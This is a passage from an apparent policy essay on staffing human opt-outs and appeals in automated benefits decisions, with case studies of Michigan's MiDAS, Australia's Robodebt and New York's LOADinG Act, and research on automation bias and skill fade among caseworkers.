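The two routes need equal staff when o = d × a × r / h, where o is the share of claimants who opt out of automation, d is the share of claims refused, a is the share of refused claimants who appeal, r is the hours per review, and h is the hours per case handled by a person on request. This break-even point doesn't depend on the number of cases or on staff working hours, so it is the same for small and large agencies with similar cases. If 5% of refused claimants appeal, four-hour merits reviews need as many staff as human handling on request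 with an opt-out rate of 1.3%. The break-even opt-out rate falls below 0.2% if the reviews are half-hour checks, and rises to 8% if they are merits reviews and 30% of refused claimants appeal.

This agency's workload would vary widely across real appeal rates. If people challenged its decisions as often as they appeal Medicare Advantage denials, it would receive objections to about 0.9% of all its decisions and need fewer than five merits reviewers. At PIP's reconsideration rate, 20% of all decisions, it would need 107. At the rate of property tax objections in Düsseldorf-Altstadt, it would need 148, over a third of the staff needed to decide every case by hand. However, most PIP reconsiderations and property tax objections may take less than four hours, and general property revaluations don't happen every year.

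The agency also has to estimate the hours per case carefully. People with unusual circumstances may be more likely to opt out, and their cases could take longer than average. If each case took five hours, handling the 4% who opt out would take 27 caseworkers instead of 16. But some of those people would otherwise have been refused and appealed, so an agency that offers both routes would have fewer reviews to do.

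The formulas cover only the time people spend on cases, not on supervising, training or sorting requests. They also give fractions of a person, such as 0.4 of a caseworker for the opt-out. Because caseworkers take holidays and fall ill, the agency would need at least two people who can do the job. They would have about four opt-out cases a week between them, probably too few to keep their skills up without other casework.

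German tax offices avoid most of this problem because the officials who handle text entries also check many other returns. The offices had the equivalent of 96,901 full-time staff in 2024, only 0.7% fewer than in 2022, although the fully automated share of income tax assessments had risen by almost four percentage points. In such an office, an opt-out adds only the hours needed to handle the additional cases.

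Workload can also change suddenly, which an average does not show. From April to June 2026, the British benefits tribunal received 46,000 appeals, 55% more than in the same quarter of 2025, but it closed only 31,000, an increase of 9%. At the end of June, 129,000 cases were open, though a counting error may have inflated that figure by 5,000. At that quarter's pace, the tribunal would need about a year to clear them even if no new appeals arrived.

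Suppose the same thing happened at the invented agency, which has 5.3 merits reviewers for 2,000 appeals a year. In a year it would receive 3,100 appeals and decide 2,180, leaving a backlog of 920. The reviewers would need five more months to clear it, while new appeals kept arriving. So an agency that wants to answer people quickly has to employ more reviewers than the formula gives, or be able to borrow them from other teams.

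### When the software fails for everyone

The staff shortage would be much larger if the software stopped working. Suppose the invented agency has to switch its system off for a month, during which about 16,700 claims arrive. If the 16 opt-out caseworkers drop all their other work, they can decide 667 of them, or 4%. The same team would need two years to decide the remaining 16,000, even with the software running again and nobody opting out. In practice the agency would probably wait and let the repaired software decide most of them, so many people would go without money until then.

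The merits reviewers could help if they know how to decide new claims. A team of 5.3 could cover about 1.3% of the month's claims, and a team of 32 could cover 8%. Staff who only check data and rules could not decide any claims. So an appeal route that many people use, with thorough reviews, could give the agency more reserve caseworkers than an opt-out that few people choose, though neither would provide nearly enough to replace the software.

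Appeals come under more pressure if the software keeps running but makes mistakes. Suppose a faulty update doubles the refusal rate to 40% for a month, and 30% of the refused claimants appeal. The agency would receive 2,000 appeals from that month, as many as it normally gets in a year, and its 5.3 reviewers would need a full year to decide them. With half-hour checks, the agency could answer them all in 1,000 hours, but it would uphold the wrong refusals if the checks didn't cover the faulty part of the system.

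The number of caseworkers an agency needs therefore depends on how many people ask for a human, how much of each case the human has to redo, and whether people ask before or after the decision. A legislator who wants an agency to keep 16 caseworkers can't ensure that just by choosing an opt-out over an appeal. The agency may need less than one if few people know about the opt-out, but 32 if the appeal is easy to use and reopens the whole case.

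## What reviewers and caseworkers must know, and how they keep the skill

The invented agency's 16 caseworkers can handle 8,000 opt-outs a year only if all of them know how to decide a claim. Even an agency with enough staff could fail Marta if the official who opens her file understands the software but not the rent scheme.

### Knowing the system and knowing the casework

An official with system knowledge knows where the software's data came from, which rule or model produced the result, and what mistakes the system tends to make. Looking at Marta's refusal, they could see that the software added up two wage payments and compared the total with €1,800. An official with casework skill could decide her claim without the software. They would know to ask how often she is paid, and they would know when to average her pay. A data analyst may have only system knowledge, and a caseworker who retired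 before the software arrived may have only casework skill.

Rules on human review, including the ICO's draft guidance and California's rule, mostly cover what reviewers should know about the automated system. The draft guidance lists "relevant technological developments" as a training subject for reviewers, but its only hint of casework skill is the phrase "suitably qualified". New York's legislature took the same approach in 2024 when it defined meaningful human review as review by people who understand an automated system's risks, limitations and functionality, are trained to use it, and can change its decisions. An amending bill from the State Assembly struck out that definition a few months later.

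The reason is practical, since a general law on automation may cover banks, landlords and tax offices, and the only expertise their reviewers have in common is an understanding of automated systems. A benefits statute could require the other expertise that benefits reviewers need, but only if its drafters think to include it.

Caseworkers who handle opt-outs need to know more than how the automated system works, because they have no system output to review. Even when reviewers check the data and rules, they will struggle to notice a wrong answer if they don't know the right one.

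### Where the reviewers come from

Agencies often recruit reviewers from the people who make first decisions. In US disability benefits, for example, a reconsideration goes to an examiner who took no part in the original decision. Claimants who lose can then appeal to an administrative law judge, who was already a lawyer when hired. An agency could also train reviewers from scratch, but they would need somewhere to practise.

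For *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026), Magesh, Martin and colleagues watched officials in Colorado decide unemployment claims. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, the official has to work out what is missing from both accounts and write questions that will bring it out. New officials have a lot to learn on the job, and many build up their own spreadsheets of useful questions over the years. An official in California still called himself "the new guy" after 17 years. The rules are also long, with nearly 400,000 words in the part of Colorado's code on labour and employment.

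The researchers then built an AI tool to draft such questions and trained it on claims that Colorado's most experienced officials had handled, so the tool also depended on frontline staff. An agency that lays off its caseworkers may later lack good examples for retraining its system when the law changes.

The tool made little difference in a trial with eight officials, who drafted 788 sets of questions for old claims, some with its help and some without. It saved them four seconds on average, which could easily be chance, and the department's quality reviewers saw no clear improvement. It seemed to help two officials whose unaided drafts were weaker than their colleagues'. The tool ran on a small language model far behind those available in late 2026, so a newer model might do better. But a tool that improves a weak official's draft doesn't necessarily make the official better at the job,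 and the trial didn't test how officials performed after losing access to it.

If an agency recruits reviewers from its front-line caseworkers, automating the casework will eventually leave it short of reviewers. Suppose the invented agency has 32 merits reviewers and 10% of them leave each year. It needs about three replacements a year, which is easy with 400 caseworkers to choose from. For a few years after automating, it could still rehire caseworkers it had let go. If it replaces nobody, it will have about 15 reviewers after seven years. The managers who dismissed the caseworkers may have moved on by then, and they could not have seen the shortage coming from the first year's figures.

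An opt-out team could supply the replacements, but it would lose three of its 16 members each year. The agency could also hire from tribunals or advice charities. Those recruits would know the law but would need time to learn the agency's records.

### What people do when they see the machine's answer

A reviewer starts with a decision the software has already made and may simply agree with it. Green (2021) examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies call for. People often override algorithms when they shouldn't, and they keep deferring to bad advice even after training. Green worries more that such policies make things worse, because agencies and vendors can blame the human overseer for a faulty system. Green proposes instead that, before adopting an algorithm, agencies justify its use,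 show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and win public approval.

Some later experiments support the claim about people's abilities. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's research centre, had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a biased AI. The professionals did not follow the advice blindly, but they followed it equally often, 55% of the time, whether the AI was fair or biased. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

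*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to benefits work. The researchers recruited 125 people who help clients with benefits at Los Angeles nonprofits, and gave each 45 multiple-choice questions on California's version of SNAP. The 31 people in the control group saw no chatbot suggestions and got 49% right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggested answer beside each question. The researchers varied the chatbot's accuracy from 53% to 100% by choosing which suggestions would be wrong.

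A wrong chatbot suggestion lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points on questions where people working alone got 38% right. The drop was largest on easy questions, from 75% to about 30%, so many people must have given up an answer they would have found by themselves. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04), and years of experience barely helped.

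Deferring sometimes helped, though. The best chatbots raised people's accuracy by 27 points, and even the worst, which were right 53% to 73% of the time, raised it by 8. People who saw only correct suggestions still got about a third of the hard questions wrong, because they rejected good advice. An agency with accurate software might conclude that its reviewers should trust the software more.

Always agreeing with the software would be a poor policy for appeals, however, because its errors may be concentrated there. Software that is right in 95% of all cases could be wrong in half of those that reach a reviewer, and a reviewer who always agreed with it would get that half wrong too.

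The participants also differed from government reviewers. They advise clients on a dozen or more programmes but don't decide claims, and the officials who decide SNAP claims have more training in its rules. The questions were deliberately difficult, people typically spent less than 40 seconds on each, and over a third of participants failed an attention check. A reviewer with Marta's payslips and four hours might do much better.

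A field experiment with child protection workers had more encouraging results (Grimon and Mills 2025, *Better Together?*). Workers with access to an algorithm's predictions directed more investigations towards children at greater risk, without mechanically following the predictions, and hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers and algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone. These workers used predictions to help make decisions in a job they did every day, so the experiment provides little evidence about officials who only review finished decisions. But it is evidence that human judgment can still add something when an algorithm is involved.

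None of these experiments included a claimant who argued that the machine was wrong. Marta's letter and payslips would give a reviewer a specific reason to doubt the refusal, so the experiments may overstate how often reviewers defer in a real appeal. They more closely resemble a quick check in which nobody contacts the claimant.

It may help if officials form their own view before they see the software's. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the general public with people at the US Military Academy at West Point. Participants made an identification before they saw an AI's advice. Members of the public then switched to a wrong answer on that advice at a rate of 9.0%, compared with 3.9% for the West Point group. These rates can't be compared directly with those in Los Angeles, because the task was too different from benefits work. In an appeal, an agency could withhold the software's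 reasoning from the reviewer at first, but it can't easily hide the result, because people rarely appeal against an approval.

### The practice that each route provides

In the invented agency, a full-time caseworker would decide about 500 opt-out cases a year, and a full-time merits reviewer about 375 appeals. Both would get plenty of practice, but of different kinds.

When someone opts out of automation, a caseworker handles the claim from the start and so practises the whole job. Some of these claims will be routine, and seeing them helps caseworkers recognise unusual ones. But if the people who opt out mainly have complicated lives, caseworkers may see few routine claims.

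Reviewers who handle appeals see only the minority of decisions that claimants dispute. The software has already assembled a file, and the claimant has often pointed to the problem, so reviewers get less practice at finding problems themselves. But appeals tend to involve the hardest questions, and a tribunal may later tell reviewers what they got wrong, which is better feedback than most caseworkers get on routine claims.

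Appeals also give reviewers little experience of claims that the software wrongly approved, because people don't contest decisions in their favour. After some years, reviewers might be very good at spotting unfair refusals but poor at spotting claims that should be refused. If the software then failed and they had to decide new claims, they could approve too many, which could be expensive.

Half-hour checks of data and rules provide almost no casework practice, however many of them an official does.

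### How skill fades after automation

The best-known recent evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. In one study, experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of growth, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI to help find them, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI afterwards. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets out critics' serious objections to this evidence. The study covered only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and other measures, such as the number of adenomas found per procedure, did not fall significantly. An earlier randomised trial had also found that the same type of AI didn't improve detection, which makes it harder to argue that doctors had come to depend on it.

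Randomised evidence exists for people who are still learning. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment with 52 novice programmers. Those who had AI help understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and they did not work significantly faster. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, cite a similar result from schools. Students with an unrestricted AI tutor solved more problems while they had it, but once it was gone they scored below classmates who had never used it. *Resume-ing Control* (2026) reports interviews with recruiters, whose job of judging people from documents is closer to casework. Some junior recruiters feared that they could no longer do parts of the job without AI.

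None of this research followed benefits officials, and there are reasons to expect both more and less skill loss among them. The doctors and programmers kept doing the task with help, whereas a caseworker whose agency automates fully may stop deciding claims altogether. Benefit rules also change often, so even perfectly remembered knowledge becomes outdated. Casework is almost entirely mental, and *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reviews research that found people lose unused mental skills faster than physical ones.

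But a caseworker who has forgotten the averaging rule can open the manual, ask a colleague, or return to the file the next day, whereas a doctor has to spot an adenoma as it passes on a screen. Knowing when there is something to look up is probably harder to recover than the rule itself. A caseworker who no longer notices that 1 March and 29 March are four weeks apart won't search for a rule on four-weekly pay.

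Caseworkers may also leave before their skills fade. In Singh and colleagues' economic model, able workers prefer jobs that build their skills, particularly where employers can't compete on pay. Many public agencies can't, because their pay scales are fixed. A caseworker who handles four opt-outs a week, with no prospect of more, might reasonably look for another job.

### Why better software can mean weaker reserves

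An agency has less incentive to maintain its caseworkers' skill as its software improves. Gan and Gan show this with a mathematical model of an organisation that uses both people and an automated checker to find errors. Human skill costs money to maintain, and extra skill catches fewer additional errors when the checker is good, so it makes sense for the organisation to invest less in it.

In their numerical example, an organisation with the best checker finds 99.3% of errors while the checker works, against 86.8% for one with the worst. But the first organisation has stopped routine practice, so when its checker first fails it finds only 21.5% of errors, while the second finds 75.0%. Most of the gap closes within ten periods because the first organisation starts rebuilding its skills at once. These figures come from assumptions, not from observing real organisations. The managers in the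 model know that skills will fade and decide that it's worth the risk, so the loss doesn't come from carelessness or short-sightedness.

Promising to retrain people later doesn't remove the risk, because training takes time. Suppose an agency must never have fewer than 16 capable caseworkers, loses 10% of them every six months, and needs two years to train new ones. It would have to start with 22, because the team would shrink three times before the first recruits were ready.

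Some industries require regular practice to maintain skills. To keep an active licence, an American nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also take an annual operating test and rehearse specified emergencies. To fly a type of aircraft, an American airline pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in it in the previous 90 days. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but, as Gan and Gan note, it doesn't specify how those people stay competent once AI does the routine work.

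Even an agency with very few opt-outs might give its caseworkers enough practice by the reactor standard. If 200 people a year opt out, or about four a week, and two caseworkers share the cases, each gets about 75 hours of practice a quarter, more than the 56 hours in seven reactor shifts. However, each caseworker's 25 cases a quarter may not include one like Marta's, so they would also need exercises on rarer problems.

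An agency without an opt-out could have its officials practice on the thousand random reviews that would measure its error rate, which would give each of 16 people about 62 hours a quarter. If the sample included approvals, officials would also see cases that never reach them on appeal. The agency should test the results of this practice as well as count the hours, since an official could complete the hours by simply agreeing with the software.

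### New York protects the posts

New York has tried to protect public employees directly through the Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-Making in Government (LOADinG) Act, which became law in December 2024. The original version barred state agencies from using automated systems to deliver public assistance without continuing human review, and from using them to displace staff or take over their duties.

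The legislature repealed the review requirement in February 2025, before it took effect. It restored a weaker version that December and repealed that too two months later, according to the Manhattan Institute's *New York’s LOADinG Act*, a critical history by a think tank that opposes the job protections. The second repeal became law on 13 February 2026, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026). The Act's article in the technology statute, as given in the New York State Senate's *Automated Employment Decision-making In State Government* (2026), now contains only definitions and a duty to disclose software that makes employment decisions, such as hiring.

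The February 2026 bill, published by the New York State Senate, kept the job protections and extended them to counties, cities and towns. Under the bill, the use of an AI system must not cause public employees to lose their posts, hours or pay, and agencies must not transfer employees' existing duties to it. The extension matters for benefits because local offices run much of New York's food and cash assistance. *Protecting Local Government Employees from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a leaflet from the public employees' union CSEA, presents the law as protection for jobs, duties and contract rights.

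The law doesn't mention training, practice or the ability to decide a case. But the ban on transferring duties to an AI system may protect casework skill by accident, because county caseworkers who decide claims today will keep practising. The repealed review requirement might have done less for their skills, since its definition covered only knowledge of the system.

However, the protection has large gaps. The law's definition of an AI system excludes basic automation and rule-based software, so a county could probably give Marta's claim to a program with a fixed income limit without breaking the law. The legislature also deleted a ban on transferring future duties, so an agency might be able to automate a new benefit from its first day and never train a caseworker for it. It is also unclear whether a duty has been transferred when an AI system recommends a result and a caseworker formally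 decides, so the caseworker could keep the post and the formal duty but lose practice at deciding claims.

The Manhattan Institute argues that the law makes services slower and more expensive by blocking AI where it would be most useful. It found no formal disputes under the law so far, although such cases often stay private for a year or more. No court has interpreted the key terms. The job protections expire on 1 July 2028. After that, an agency could replace its caseworkers with AI, and nothing in the law would require it to keep anyone who could still decide a claim.

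## What happened to appeals when automated systems made mass errors

In the 2010s, Michigan and Australia let software decide whether people on benefits had been overpaid, often without an official examining the case first. Both systems made false or unlawful accusations on a huge scale. People in both places could appeal, and their appeals often succeeded, but the software kept making the same errors in other cases.

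### Michigan's fraud system

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide who qualified for unemployment benefits and who had obtained them by fraud. The agency fined some innocent people tens of thousands of dollars, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). MiDAS cost $47 million and ran for nearly two years without active human oversight, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

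Many of the false accusations came from averaging quarterly wages. Suppose a shop assistant earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the other nine weeks. Averaged over 13 weeks, her pay looks like $400 a week, so she seems to have hidden wages in the nine weeks when she earned nothing. A caseworker could have cleared this up with one call to her employer. Averaging would have helped Marta because she is paid the same amount every four weeks, but it gives the wrong answer for someone whose work has stopped, so a caseworker has to be able to tell the two cases apart.

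Records that the Detroit Free Press obtained also point to a fault in how MiDAS imported data, which meant that it often accused people without all the necessary information.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's computer decided more than 20,000 fraud cases alone, and staff had some involvement in roughly 28,000 others, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

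Anyone accused of fraud could appeal, but only by a deadline, and many did not learn of the accusation in time. *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (Open Minds, 2017) reports the state auditor's finding that in 2014 the agency had failed to give people proper notice, so they could not appeal on time. The agency also needed to explain its accusations better, since it is hard to answer a charge without knowing which weeks' wages are in dispute.

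Those who did appeal nearly always won. The auditor found that the fraud finding was upheld in only 8% of appeals. When the agency reviewed the cases that the computer had decided alone, it found that 93% of the findings were wrong. The success rate on appeal is normally a poor guide to uncontested decisions, but here it was 92%, almost the same as the error rate in the agency's review. The two figures may cover somewhat different cases, since some appeals could have involved decisions that staff had worked on. Even so, losing about nine appeals in ten gave the agency a strong reason to check everyone else's case without waiting for more appeals.

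The cases with some staff involvement had a lower error rate, but the agency still overturned 6,872 of the 14,454 it had reviewed by May 2017, or 47.5%. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had originally averaged the person's wages, so staff involvement didn't stop officials from accepting averaged wages as proof. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so staff involvement doesn't necessarily explain the lower error rate.

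The agency stopped using the computer to decide fraud cases in August 2015 and returned the decisions to trained staff. After the agency published the 93% figure in December 2016, US Representative Sander Levin called for all the fraud findings to be re-examined and argued that "the state simply has to now take the initiative" (Michigan Public, 2016). The agency expected to finish checking the partly staffed cases by the end of July 2017, almost two years after it had ended automatic decisions.

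This was a lot of work for an agency that had automated to reduce its workload. At four hours each, which the invented benefits agency allows for a full merits review, 48,000 cases would take 128 people a year. That agency's fallback staff could clear only a small part of the claims from a one-month outage, whereas MiDAS made fraud decisions for 22 months.

Estimates of the number of people wrongly accused vary. The usual figure of at least 20,000 roughly covers the cases that the computer decided alone. The total would be about 32,000 if the agency later overturned the remaining cases, which staff had partly handled, at the same rate. Bridge Michigan puts the total at 40,000 and reports that many of those people had to pay restitution. The state agreed to broad reforms in 2017 and paid $20 million to settle a class action in late 2022, nine years after MiDAS began. It also awarded Deloitte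 a $78 million contract to replace the system, more than MiDAS had cost.

### Australia's Robodebt

Australia had matched benefit records with tax data for years before it automated the work. Each year, compliance officers at the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, picked out about 20,000 of the most suspicious discrepancies. An officer checked the person's file, contacted them and, if that didn't settle the matter, required their employer to give more detail. The royal commission that later investigated Robodebt described this older process in its overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

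In July 2015 the department began replacing these checks with the scheme later known as Robodebt. Its software took a person's pay from tax records, divided it evenly across the fortnights in the period the employer had given, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. If the averaged figure was higher and the person didn't explain the difference, the system raised a debt, often with a 10% penalty. By law, benefits depended on what people had actually earned in each fortnight, so the method failed for casual workers, students and anyone else with uneven pay.

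The new system also sent about 20,000 notices a week, which had been a year's workload under the old system, according to the Australian Senate. Compliance officers no longer investigated most cases, and managers told them to send callers to the website. The officers struggled with the new system too.

The first letter, sent before any debt existed, asked the person to confirm or update their income online and warned that the department might otherwise rely on the tax figures. Staff left the compliance division's phone number off the letter so that people would have to respond online. Many letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that people no longer checked, because the scheme went back about five years. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact.

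Some people who responded logged on, saw the correct total for the year and confirmed it, without any warning that the system would then average it and raise a debt. Others needed payslips from employers that had gone out of business, and the department's website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months.

Once the system had raised a debt, it sent another letter, which did mention the right to a merits review. In this respect Australia did better than Michigan. But many recipients were vulnerable and poorly equipped to understand or challenge a debt, as Murphy (2021) noted in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the judgment that approved the first class action settlement.

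People could ask the department for an internal review and then go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Between 2016 and 2022, the tribunal's first tier questioned income averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it in about 114, according to Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*. (A minister quoted in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* gave the first figure as 424.) About four in five of these decisions went against averaging, but there was only about one decision for every 800 people with an unlawful debt. Many more people had probably objected to the department, sent in payslips, or simply paid.

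In November 2019 the government conceded in a test case that a debt based on averaging was invalid. It had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These figures are not directly comparable to Michigan's 93%, because a debt based only on averaging had no legal basis even if the person had been overpaid. Some people were found to owe money when officials recalculated their debts from payslips.

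Refunds began in July 2020, and the class action was first settled in 2021 for A$112 million. The royal commission, which reported in July 2023, uncovered thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen, and the lawyers used them to reopen the settlement. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, approved a new settlement on 23 June 2026. Under it, the government will pay up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million for compensation and up to A$60 million for working out each person's share.

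Most eligible people can choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or ask for an individual assessment, which could lead to a much larger payment. The new settlement also covers people who suffered psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt had contributed to the death. Several people had taken their own lives while the government was pursuing them. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, the fixed payments are expected to end in March 2027 and the individual payments to start in mid-2028. The individual payments would then start 13 years after the first debts.

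Robodebt has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. That total seems to include all the cancelled debts, about A$1 billion of which the government had never collected. Refunds and settlements alone come to about A$1.4 billion. Ministers had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

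### Would an opt-out have helped?

Letting people opt out would probably not have helped much in Michigan. A claimant filling in a form for unemployment benefits would have had no reason to think about a fraud check that might happen months later, and many people didn't learn of the accusation until it was too late even to appeal. Governments also tend to exempt fraud detection from opt-outs, as M-24-10 did. If the shop assistant had opted out and reached an official who averaged her wages, she might still have ended up among the 6,872.

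In Australia, the first letter arrived before the decision, so the department could have printed a phone number on it and a box that read "I want an officer to check my file". An officer would then have called the employer, as officers did before 2015, and many false debts would never have existed. But if only 40% of people responded to the letter, at least 60% would not have ticked the box. They would have included the people who had moved house, who most needed an officer to check their case before the system raised a debt.

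The department would also have struggled to staff human checks on request. If one person in ten had ticked the box on 20,000 letters a week, officers would have had about 104,000 files a year to check, five times the old workload. The planned savings depended on keeping officers out of the process, so the department would have had good reason to hide the box or claim it lacked the staff.

An opt-out might still have helped expose the errors. Officers checking some files by hand would have repeatedly seen that the averaged figure was wrong, and the department could have compared their results with the software's. That assumes managers would have listened. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended better ways for front-line staff to give feedback and for managers to respond to it, which suggests that managers often hadn't listened to staff.

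In both cases, I think people would have been better protected if an official had investigated before the agency accused anyone, without waiting for a request.

 Australia gave this up in 2015, the same year that Michigan went back to it.

### Correcting one decision and correcting the system

In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Australian tribunal, set aside a Robodebt, reasoning that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment and so could not create a debt in law. Carney had invited the department to the hearing and asked it to answer specific legal questions. The department did not attend, and sent written submissions that did not answer two of the questions.

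A reviewer looked at the facts and the law and cancelled the debt of the person who had appealed. The department's lawyers decided that there were no grounds to challenge the ruling, but the department carried on averaging for everyone else. It didn't mention the ruling to the tribunal in later cases, although its duties as a government litigant required it to.

The government had other warnings besides Carney's. Murphy counted about 29 tribunal decisions against averaging by the end of May 2017, and wrote that the government could have prevented much of the hardship by following them or appealing to a court. It did neither for another two and a half years. In June 2017 a Senate committee recommended pausing the scheme, but the government declined.

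The department had a reason not to appeal, since the tribunal's second tier usually published its decisions and the first tier did not. In May 2018 someone in the department advised against a challenge because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena", according to Kyrou. By accepting each defeat, the department could give up only the debt in that case and keep the others. *Like reading your own obituary*, in The Canberra Times, quotes the royal commission's conclusion that the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, "was shielded from the adverse publicity" that would have followed.

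The department had some arguments on its side. First-tier rulings did not bind it in other cases, and the tribunal's members disagreed with one another, with 114 decisions in favour of averaging. The manager of the department's appeals branch also told the royal commission that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year, and that she had never read Carney's decision, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

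That is about 33 decisions per person per year. Not everyone in the branch could have assessed a legal ruling, but a few lawyers could have sorted the decisions by subject and passed the important ones to senior staff. Nobody had set up a system to do this, and the head of the department never heard about the rulings against averaging.

The 400 staff are evidence that a well-staffed appeal route is not enough. Robodebt's reviewers recalculated many debts from payslips, but they could do this without asking why the first figure was wrong or how many other people had the same problem. To correct the system, an agency needs someone to look for patterns in the appeals it loses and someone senior enough to switch the software off. It then has to reopen the cases of people who never complained, as Michigan eventually did.

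Australia has since tried to make rulings harder to ignore. A new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024. It must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law or have major implications for policy, and it can compel an agency to attend a hearing. Its president must report systemic problems to ministers and can send an important case to a senior panel, whose rulings most other members must take into account. Kyrou believed that a tribunal with these powers would have begun to act on Robodebt by March 2017 at the latest, and that its president could then have sent the next suitable case to the panel. But Kyrou conceded that the department could have avoided a ruling by offering to settle.

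The royal commission also recommended that the government stop collecting a debt while someone is disputing it, unless a law expressly allows collection to continue. This would protect people who appeal and give an agency less to gain from a slow review.

Publishing a ruling doesn't guarantee that an agency will follow it. In August 2024 the old tribunal cast doubt on how the Department of Social Services recalculated debts affected by income apportionment, a different method of assigning pay to benefit periods. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) records that two months later the department announced it would review the debts according to its own reading of the law. The department may have had good legal reasons, and because it disagreed in public this time, claimants and their lawyers knew what they had to contest.

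### The systems nobody investigates

The Michigan and Australian systems are a poor sample of automated government systems. They are well known because their failures were large enough to lead to audits, lawsuits and, in Australia, a royal commission. If an agency loses five appeals over a wrong income limit, then promptly fixes the software and repays everyone affected, few people outside the agency will hear of it. So the two cases show that a bad system can continue despite hundreds of successful appeals, but not how often this happens. They also don't show how well an opt-out would have worked, because neither system offered one.

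Some agencies do seem to learn from appeals. The Ombudsman looked at four Australian agencies and praised Comcare, which handles workers' compensation, for its strategy of learning from tribunal cases. The tax office has long run a programme of test cases to settle disputed points of law. But most of the four had no agency-wide approach to improving their decisions after tribunal rulings, and they made particularly little use of cases they had settled.

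A fairer test would take a random sample of automated systems, including unremarkable ones, and track what each agency did after it first lost an appeal because of a software fault. It would need records of small corrections, which agencies have little reason to publish.

### Australian job seekers, 2022 to 2024

A smaller Australian case came to light more recently. Job seekers on benefits can lose their payments if they persistently fail to meet requirements such as completing set activities. Officials once had to cancel or reduce the payment when this happened. A 2022 law change gave them discretion to consider the person's circumstances first, but nobody updated the largely automated system to include that step, according to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*.

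The system went on cancelling payments until July 2024. Wong and Mitchell's *Shadows of robodebt as welfare unlawfully cancelled* reports that it cut off 964 people. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* found the cancellations unlawful. The employment department had also failed to set up a framework of digital protections that Parliament had required more than three years earlier.

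These people had a stronger right on paper than an opt-out or an appeal, because an official was supposed to consider every case before the payment stopped. An appeal might have helped some of them, but they would have needed to know about a discretion that the agencies had left out of the software. The Commonwealth Ombudsman heard about the problem from the department's staff, who briefed the office in November 2024, and from a welfare charity, the Australian Council of Social Service, which raised concerns the following month.

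This time the cancellations stopped before the Ombudsman began to investigate, and far fewer people lost money than under Robodebt. Putting the cancellations right has still been slow. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025), examined how the agencies were doing this. In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework*, DEWR promised to remove automated decisions where the law requires a person to decide, and to compensate those most likely to have suffered. To work out what the department owes, officials will have to examine each person's circumstances at the time of the cancellation, which they should have done before stopping the payment.

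## Whether a human decision is worth requesting

Good software can make fewer mistakes than the officials it replaces. A caseworker might keep Marta waiting for weeks and be no more likely to get her claim right. Robodebt and MiDAS make a human decision seem clearly worth requesting, but those systems were unusually bad. Legal scholars disagree about whether the law should guarantee people a human decision or a good decision, whether or not a human makes it.

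### Marta's chances before and after the decision

An opt-out can prevent harm, such as an eviction, that an appeal can only partly repair. Supporters also defend the opt-out on grounds of choice and dignity. Some people object to having a program decide their case, even correctly, and for them an appeal comes too late. An opt-out lets them refuse without proving that the program makes mistakes.

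Post-decision review concentrates on people who have lost something, which often makes it cheaper.

Marta's choice depends partly on her chances. If she lets the software decide first, her chance of eventually getting help with her rent is:

s + (1 − s) × a × w

Here s is the chance that the software approves her claim, a is the chance that she appeals if it refuses, and w is the chance that she wins the appeal. If she opts out, h is the chance that a caseworker approves her claim, leaving aside any appeal against the caseworker's decision.

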